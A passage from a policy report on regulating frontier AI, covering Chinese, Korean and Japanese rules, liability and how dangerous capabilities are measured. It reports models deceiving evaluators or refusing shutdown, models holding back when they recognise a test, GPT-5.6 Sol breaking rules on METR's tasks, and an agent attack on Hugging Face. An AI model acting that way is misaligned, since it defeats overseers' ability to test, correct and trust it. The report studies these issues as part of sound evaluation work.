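Chinese officials do take severe misuse seriously, but they address it mostly in other documents. TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in their Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They add that the framework covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and introduces a scheme for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework's technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life.

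Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says it keeps the earlier structure but updates how it classifies and addresses risks. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that the framework discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down, and sorts risks into five levels. Under the framework, each AI agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, a person should approve its high-risk actions, and its credentials should end when it is retired. The framework also classes foreign export controls that cut off China's supplies as a safety risk.

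The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made a similar point about cyberattacks that day. In an article summarised by etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), he warned that American models such as Claude Mythos had greatly reduced the skill and money needed for an attack, and called for a platform to supervise AI security.

None of this yet sets a binding limit on dangerous capability. The pass marks don't cover the dangers that worry security officials, which appear only in the advice. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes the contents of version 3.0 as recommendations, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring them. The recommendations could gain more force, however. According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, which in turn shape the rules for each industry. Merits & Tree also reports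 that China's planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on an AI law.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It has one set of rules for uses of AI and another for very large models. Developers whose training computation exceeds a threshold set by decree must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. These duties can cover help with weapons or cyberattacks, which China's test does not mention, but they include no common test or pass mark. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents, including the Korean act, and found that such rules often describe the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give companies too little practical guidance on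 carrying one out.

The early evidence concerns uses of AI. The act identifies ten high-impact areas, including energy, health care, hiring, lending and education, and a company can ask the government whether its system counts. By September 2026 the government had received only about ten such requests, according to OhmyNews, and the science ministry was revising its guideline, aiming to finish in January 2027. Companies may have found the categories clear or preferred not to ask. The number of requests is not evidence of how developers of the largest models handle severe risks.

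Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, promotes research and use, and expects companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can look into harmful cases and offer guidance, but the law sets no fines for companies that ignore the guidance. More detailed expectations are in non-binding texts, which Kyrychenko and colleagues say include a set of social principles and governance guidelines for business. This approach gives Japan flexibility, much as voluntary testing does in Britain, but it also makes the law's effect hard to judge because there are no passes, failures or penalties to count.

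### Relevance and measurability

China has shown that a government can run a numerical test on a large scale. More than a thousand filed services have gone through the procedure, and even Apple has had to. This was possible partly because China chose hazards that people and software can recognise in a written answer, but that choice also makes the test a poor guide to catastrophic misuse.

Officials could make the test more relevant while keeping numerical pass marks. They could require a separate pass for each severe risk, so that good answers about discrimination could not offset bad ones about pathogens. They could also write secret questions for independent specialists to ask. These changes would make a pass harder to fake, but the test would still mostly measure whether the model refuses. Measuring uplift instead would require elicitation and studies with human participants, which are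 slower and more expensive, and experts may disagree about what the results mean. Before setting a pass mark for weapons or cyberattacks, a government would need evidence that the score rises and falls with the real danger.

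## The case for regulating uses and assigning liability instead

Some critics doubt that any score for a model could accurately measure the danger, because the danger also depends on who is using the model and what defences they face. They would rather strengthen those defences, make developers pay for harm, or supervise the whole company. Other critics, concerned with fundamental rights, accept duties for models but think the Code prioritises the wrong dangers.

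### The same answer for a defender and an attacker

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* that questions about a model's safety have no clear meaning until someone specifies where and how people will use it. For example, a phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask a colleague to look at a document. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

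Software flaws raise the same problem. Suppose a hospital technician gives a model the code of the hospital's record system and asks it to look for weaknesses. The model finds one that lets outsiders log in without a password, and the technician uses the answer to write a patch. A criminal with the same code could get the same answer and use it to lock the hospital out of its records, unless the hospital had already installed the patch. The harm depends partly on how quickly the hospital updates its software, which no test of the model can measure.

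Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information on making pathogens is already online. The harder steps for an attacker are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or catching an infection, and spreading the pathogen. A model could help with these steps, but most of the questions would be about ordinary biology. A student or an attacker might ask why a cell culture keeps dying, and the model cannot distinguish them. A company that makes DNA to order is better placed to identify an attacker, because it knows the exact sequence, the customer's name and the delivery address. It can refuse to send part of a dangerous virus to a person with no laboratory, although this achieves little if that person can order from a supplier that doesn't check.

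Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be at points like these, where attackers use a model's output. They give the examples of email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, but patching and DNA screening are defences of the same kind. They still see a role for testing models, mainly as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They argue that outsiders should lead this testing because a developer has little reason to look for misuse that it cannot prevent. They also think monitoring accounts is easier than building safety into a model, since an analyst who sees hundreds of requests can judge a customer's purpose better than a model can from one. They accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which they think a model should refuse to produce in any context.

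Part of the argument is now dated. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited their own finding that open models added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If the company's own account is roughly right, hospitals may struggle to install patches fast enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also deals mainly with misuse, so it is less useful for understanding incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

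In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. For example, a developer can remove detailed virology from its training data once, whereas DNA screening works only if nearly every supplier does it. The European Commission's Code also makes some allowance for context, since its signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as they can foresee, what software others will build the model into and how much computing power it will have when it runs. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against certifying a model as safe for every purpose, but much weaker against requiring a developer to make attacks harder.

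### Rules for the people who use AI

If the danger depends on how AI is used, a legislature could regulate those uses. The EU does this for recruitment, lending and exams, and Texas considered a similar bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to services or jobs.

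*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws regulating uses of AI can burden far more people than rules for developers. Under the Texas bill, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The paper also points out that if training gives a model a tendency to deceive, its users cannot detect or correct it.

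Use rules are even weaker against deliberate attacks, because terrorists will not comply with requirements such as impact assessments. The rules work best when the user is a business that officials can find and inspect, so they are better suited to preventing discrimination than to controlling weapons.

### Making developers pay

Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of misuse, but see no legal tool that would make developers do so. Supporters of liability think tort law, the law on compensating people for injuries, could become that tool.

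Under negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would hold developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the company has access to the evidence about training and safety decisions.

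Liability is attractive because nobody has to write a technical standard in advance. A developer that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and may know of methods that no official has considered. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) also proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer's tests and security and set a premium, and it could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem. A new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. Insurers that underestimated the risk would lose their own money, unlike an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays.

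Weil cites fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned and so backed the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. But the insurance has to rest on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone probably won't make companies take account of the costs they impose on others.

Not all tort scholars want strict liability. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets a court weigh a model's benefits to outsiders, such as a hospital technician who finds a flaw before a criminal does. He would make carelessness easier to prove by letting a jury infer it when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against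 injury by more than the extra safety is worth, which would hurt the people it was meant to protect.

### Damage that nobody can pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that risk. The safeguard would save society $5 billion on average but the company only $250 million, because the company can't lose more than it has. A company that looked only at its own finances would not buy the safeguard.

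Insurance offers limited help. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In the example, that would raise the saving to $350 million, shared between the company and its insurer, but the safeguard would still cost far more. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion judgment but that many start-ups plausibly could not. His company figures date from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since.

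He also doubts that a lack of assets is the industry's main problem. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if they had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. He thinks the race for customers and the founders' overconfidence matter at least as much. He proposes a specialised insurer that would cover only catastrophic risks. Ideally, the developers would own it together, which would give them a financial reason to monitor one another.

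Weil accepts that ordinary insurance cannot cover the worst cases and proposes several additions. American nuclear operators all have to contribute after an accident at any one reactor, and AI developers could share the cost of a catastrophe in the same way. Government could cover losses above that, as it does for terrorism, although a promise of public money might make companies less careful. Courts could also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a company narrowly avoids a disaster. If one catastrophe costing $1 trillion occurred for every 10,000 minor incidents of the same kind, adding $100 million to the damages for each minor incident would make developers pay for the whole risk in advance. But nobody knows the real ratio, so a court would have to estimate it for an event that has never happened.

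In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that this method fails if no smaller incidents precede a catastrophe. He also doubts that liability can handle long chains of causes. If false stories written with AI helped to swing an election, no voter would have an obvious claim against the developer. A claim over a biological attack could be nearly as difficult. If the attacker used a model, two textbooks and a former colleague's advice, the victims would have to show that the model made a difference, and the attacker might be dead or might have used a copy of the model that kept no records.

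Liability can make companies less careful. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer has less reason to investigate a danger if its findings could later help somebody sue it. This is especially harmful in AI, because the developers hold most of the expertise. A company facing a ruinous judgment may also take bigger risks, since it has little left to lose. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. His support for binding mitigation is more persuasive because he still defends a large role for the courts.

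### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation. Their sample text covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare this to banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

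Some dangers come from how a company operates or from its models in combination, rather than from any one model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security, or let a rival government steal a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, yet the two could be dangerous together. A company-level rule could cover the combination. It could also require regular reports on new capabilities, so lawyers would not have to argue about whether an update counts as a new model.

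Companies might try to avoid such a law by splitting their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that only a few firms could plausibly be at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from companies that spend too little to be covered, and that their approach may not be enough if such models spread widely.

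Supporters of model-level rules can also reply that good management does not make a model harmless. A company could vet its staff, appoint a risk officer and report on time, and still release a model that helps people make a pathogen, so somebody has to test the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not deny this. The two approaches already overlap, since the state laws select companies by revenue as well as by the computation used in training, and the Code covers staff responsibilities and theft.

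The US government may go further towards supervising companies. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal first to that agency and then to a federal court.

### Rights and the Code's appendix

Under the Code's first appendix, companies must always assess the four specified risks, but they decide which risks to fundamental rights count as systemic.

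Suppose Larch, the hypothetical company that signed the Code, finds that its model ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names lower than equally qualified people. Larch must consider this risk, but if older models show the same bias, it can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and so is not systemic. If that argument holds, Larch need not write scenarios, set risk tiers or add safeguards for the bias under the Code, though it could not use the same argument to drop biological weapons from its assessment.

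Under the European Commission's Code, companies should settle doubts about the appendix in good faith, based on the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition is the main obstacle to covering a wider range of harms. The Code's chairs also asked the Commission to state that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models. If it did, most discrimination and many privacy harms would probably fall outside the duties. Harms to democracy would be more likely to be covered, because large-scale manipulation is one of the four risks that companies must address.

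Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act handles this better. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology, and the risks they must assess include those to fundamental rights and elections. A threshold based on reach makes sense for discrimination, because a mediocre model that thousands of employers use can exclude more people than an advanced one that few can afford. Hacker and colleagues give the example of one biased language model distorting hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

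The best defence of the short list of risks is that officials have limited time. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and a unit that had to examine every social harm might assess the risks from pathogens poorly. A second set of duties based on a model's reach could cover widespread bias without taking specialists away from work on weapons.

### Combining the approaches

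Downstream defences are easy to combine with safeguards on the model. If the model's safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, and DNA screening stops nine in ten of those who remain, one in a hundred gets through. The real proportion would probably be higher, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat one barrier is more likely to defeat the other.

Liability can also support binding rules. A court could treat the Code as evidence of what a careful developer does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that cause harm after failing to hire independent investigators, which would partly correct the incentive not to investigate.

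Conflict arises when companies want protection from lawsuits in return for following the rules. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which certification by an approved private body would help a company in court without fully shielding it. Weil objects to full shields because a protected company has little reason to do more than the certificate requires. Companies can fairly reply that they need to know when they have done enough.

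The critics also disagree with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor want fewer requirements on the model, while the rights critics want its developer to be held responsible for more kinds of harm. Strict liability could weaken the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If a developer had to pay for every attack that its model assisted but earned little from the attacks it helped prevent, it might stop the model from looking for software flaws at all. The hospital technician would then lose the tool, and the flaw in the record system would remain.

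## Whether dangerous capabilities can be measured

A pass mark like China's and a risk tier in a company's safety framework both turn a test result into a decision about a model. The decision is only as good as the link between the result and the harm. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical company that signed the Code, finds that its new model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. To learn how dangerous the model is, Larch has to reason through four quantities:

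1. the score on the test;
2. the model's ability at the real task, such as working out why an experiment failed;
3. uplift, or how much the model would help an attacker;
4. the change in expected harm, which also depends on how many people try, what else stands in their way and how much damage a success would cause.

The reasoning can fail at any step. The test may miss one of the model's abilities. The model may give a correct answer that a novice can't use, or help an attacker with a step they could already complete. The later steps in the reasoning are also much harder to check. Larch could repeat an exam in an afternoon, but a trial of uplift takes months, and nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe by experiment.

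### Whether the score is right

Testers see only the abilities they manage to draw out of a model. This process, called elicitation, can involve giving the model more computing time, connecting it to tools, improving its instructions or training it further on similar tasks. Without this work, a low score may only reflect a poor test. Even after careful elicitation, the score is a lower bound on the model's abilities, since an attacker might later find a technique the testers missed.

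Results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, show how much a model's measured capability depends on who operates it. When the nonprofit SecureBio gave parts of the test to about three dozen experts, they averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices using large language models (LLMs) scored 28%, while recent models working without a person scored between 55% and 61%. If a regulator set a limit of 50%, the models would exceed it when working alone but not when used by novices. The models' own scores are a better guide to what they can do, while the novices' score better reflects what an untrained person gets out of them today. That score could rise even if the models stayed the same, because people may get better at using them.

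A model can also recognise a test and hold back. It might learn to do this in training without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to write software to detect emissions tests. Testers can look for signs in the model's written reasoning or make the test resemble ordinary use. They can also train the model briefly on a few examples of the task. If its score then rises by more than those examples could have taught it, it was probably holding back before. These checks can catch a model that is holding back, but they cannot prove that a model isn't, because its written reasoning may be incomplete and it may recognise even a realistic test.

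A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks, can give misleading scores. A wrong answer key marks good answers as mistakes, and a model can score well from memory if the questions have leaked into its training data. A benchmark can also become too easy. In an essay for METR (2026), an American organisation that tests frontier models, an evaluator explains that companies used to rule out danger by citing benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. That stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A very low score had been reassuring because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't help much in a laboratory, but a high score doesn't establish whether it can.

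Scoring rules can matter as much as the questions. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Sol broke the rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way, so the estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts. R&D World gives three values:

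| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. If a law required extra safeguards above 40 hours, Sol would not need them under the usual rule but would under either of the others.

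None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting cheating as failure suits a test of whether a model can do the work properly, but it ignores the skill of finding a way round a restriction, which an attacker would value. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving the attempts out removes data on some of the most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. A regulator could get consistent numbers by choosing one rule in advance, but they would not be more accurate.

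### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on whether a model's abilities give its users uplift comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

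The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in that does not cause disease. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

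The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) managed this. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, but with only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

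The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on outcomes this rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

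The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Some of the partial results also favoured the LLM group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

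The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for people like these using models from mid-2025. If LLMs had made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the pooled estimate would almost certainly have been higher. But the trial cannot rule out that LLMs doubled the chance of success, had no effect or slightly reduced it. Even a modest increase could matter if many people tried. For the core sequence, the same statistical model estimates that novices with LLMs were 1.32 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the internet group's success rate of 66 per 1,000 novices, this would mean about 87 successes per 1,000 with LLMs, or about 155 at the top of the interval.

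The trial also has little bearing on trained biologists, or on novices who have practised with the models for longer than the participants' four-hour course. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Why the models helped so little

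LLMs helped far more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets for which experts' scores were available, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the LLMs could give.

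Accuracy on questions and success in laboratory work are different measures, so subtracting one result from the other isn't meaningful. Still, the contrast suggests that a regulator who relied only on computer-based tests would have overestimated how much 2025 models helped novices in a laboratory.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill learned by doing. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells more clearly than text does. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better models may add little until they can teach it.

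The other, less comforting explanation is bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials for the DNA task had asked for the correct ones. But many had asked for several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on step was therefore up to 41%, rather than the 21% obtained by counting all 56.

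Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This suggests that uplift has grown, but better advice in a transcript does not show that a person would succeed in a laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work in November. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed.

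In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also question how much protection inexperience offers, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Their argument deserves serious consideration because it draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but it is not a measurement. The trial gives them some support, since well over half of the participants learned to keep human cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, which suggests that inexperience does offer some protection.

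### From uplift to expected harm

Even a precise measurement of uplift would not show how many more people were likely to die. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a lack of information is only one of an attacker's obstacles. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's research on AI and biotechnology, says the risk along the whole path to an attack is "really hard" to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

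Successful biological attacks are so rare that past cases help little in estimating the risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit on long-term risks, as saying that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do seldom have the expertise. A model that supplied it might change that, but nobody knows how many people are held back only by a lack of skill. If the number is close to zero, even a large uplift in skill would add little harm.

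Researchers can at least ask people to estimate how trial results relate to the risk of an outbreak. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a strong forecasting record, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked for the probability that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks.

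On this estimate, a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk. The increase is smaller than the uplift, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of several barriers and because the question included accidents, many of which would happen without help from a model. If officials trusted these figures, they could use them to judge how much uplift was too much.

There are good reasons not to trust these estimates that far. In the first survey, a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covers a 200-fold range. The respondents also overestimated how much of the LLM group would succeed in the trial. Their median forecast was 27%, and the virologists' median was 40%, but the true figure was 5.2%. The respondents' answers were closer together after they learned the result, but this does not show that they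 became more accurate, and there is no outcome to check them against.

### Ten attempts on a simulated network

In cyber security, the test can be much closer to the real task, because an attack on a computer network takes place on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A frontier model finished all 32 in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

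This is clear evidence that both versions can carry out a long attack, but much weaker evidence of how reliably they do it. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur in only about one in 40 such tests, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare. Any rate in between fits the data reasonably well.

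The improvement is also uncertain. Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%, which overlaps heavily with the range for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. For the earlier version, 30 successes in a hundred runs would narrow the range to about 21% to 40%, at ten times the cost.

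Variation between runs matters most under a rule that treats a model's failure to complete an attack as proof of safety. A model that would succeed in a quarter of its attempts has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. If a standard allowed ten runs and the company could repeat the test whenever the model succeeded, some capable models would pass.

The share of runs in which a model finishes the whole attack can also change abruptly when its success rate on each step changes slowly. Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard and independent. A model that completed each step 96.3% of the time would finish the attack in 30% of its runs, and one that completed each step 98.4% of the time would finish in 60%. Counting completed steps would therefore give earlier warning than counting finished attacks.

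The simulation measures what a model can do by itself, but it has no comparison group of attackers without the model. An expert team might have completed the same attack anyway, so the model would mainly save it time, whereas a criminal with no training could gain a new ability. Retrying would also help an attacker, since three independent attempts at a 30% success rate give about a 66% chance of at least one success. Against a real organisation, however, the first failed attempt might alert someone who then closes the security gap.

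### Persuasion without an agreed limit

Researchers can measure manipulation's effect on people directly but do not agree on how much is dangerous, which is the opposite of the problem with biology. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

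Because the study compares AI with skilled people, it measures ability and something close to uplift. A campaign that replaced its canvassers with AI might expect to raise more money, or raise the same amount with fewer conversations. Few results in biology or cyber security are as directly useful for predicting what a model will change.

But raising three times as much money as a canvasser does not establish that a model poses a systemic risk. Raising money by honest argument is legal and often admirable, though the same skill could support a campaign of lies. Reach may matter more than skill. A model that persuaded 1% of a million listeners would change 10,000 minds, while a far more persuasive model with a thousand listeners could change at most a thousand.

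A regulator could set the limit by how persuasive a model is compared with humans, how many people it reaches, or how well it persuades people of falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues' systems might exceed the first limit, but officials would learn almost nothing from that about whether they exceed the other two. A larger study would make the ratio more precise, but it would not settle which limit to use, because that depends on which kinds of influence a society decides to tolerate.

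### Whether present methods meet the Code's standard

The European Commission's Code requires full evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into three parts. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test, through measures such as large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

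The Code requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by the model. Companies must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in their own risk scenarios, and give the model the kinds of tools that customers are likely to connect to it. Testers need suitable expertise, enough computing power, access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

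Automated tests can achieve internal validity. A company can run a simulated attack a hundred times, check the records for cheating and publish the uncertainty in the results. The laboratory trial also followed most of the Code's examples, with random assignment, blinded assessment and a plan registered in advance, but it lacked statistical power. Testing of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that even experienced evaluators may not get a usable number.

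Automated tests are also easier to reproduce than the biology trial. Another laboratory can rerun an automated test if it has the same model version and software, though this is harder to arrange when the questions are secret. Repeating the trial would mean recruiting another 150 or so novices for eight weeks. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says that a team of four worked on it for more than a year. A major biology benchmark costs a comparable amount but can test the next model within days.

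External validity is the weakest part. The Code lets a company demonstrate it by documenting, among other things, how the test environment differs from the real world. This is useful, but a list of differences does not show how much they change the result. In biology, the most realistic check so far found a much smaller effect than the computer-based tests suggested. In cyber security, the equivalent check would compare simulated attacks with attempts on defended networks, which a company can make only with the owners' permission.

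The elicitation rule is practical for a scenario about a lone novice, because a company can hire novices or imitate them. It is much harder to apply to a scenario about a team of specialists with months to work, and hardest to apply to techniques that nobody has invented yet. Expert teams are also the attackers who could do the most damage. According to METR's essay, trials with such teams would be more difficult to run, partly because success is harder to define when the task is original research.

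Time is a separate obstacle. Twenty business days is four weeks, half as long as the laboratory trial took, not counting preparation. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Companies will therefore have to rely on quicker tests when they release a model. METR's essay proposes running larger trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do. This would work for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because the company can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

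A careful company can probably still comply with the Code, because the Code asks only for the state of the art. Compliance would show that the company used the best available methods, but not that those methods were accurate enough to support a numerical limit on uplift. The methods can show that a model can complete a defined task and, with enough runs, that one version is better at it than another. Both findings help in deciding when to add safeguards or investigate further.

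Under the Code, the safety margin should cover the remaining error, taking into account missed abilities and the past accuracy of similar assessments. That record of accuracy is short and mixed. LLMs helped novices in the laboratory less than most forecasters expected, but Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. A company would therefore find reasons to set a wide margin but no basis for a particular figure.

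The Code lets a company skip independent outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one, apart from a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. The exemption therefore depends heavily on the tests that have lost the most usefulness over time. If the old model already answers nearly every question correctly, a much more capable successor can hardly score any higher. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, and the benchmarks must be state of the art, so officials could reject a test that had become too easy if they noticed the problem.

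## Whether safeguards against misuse can be tested to a standard

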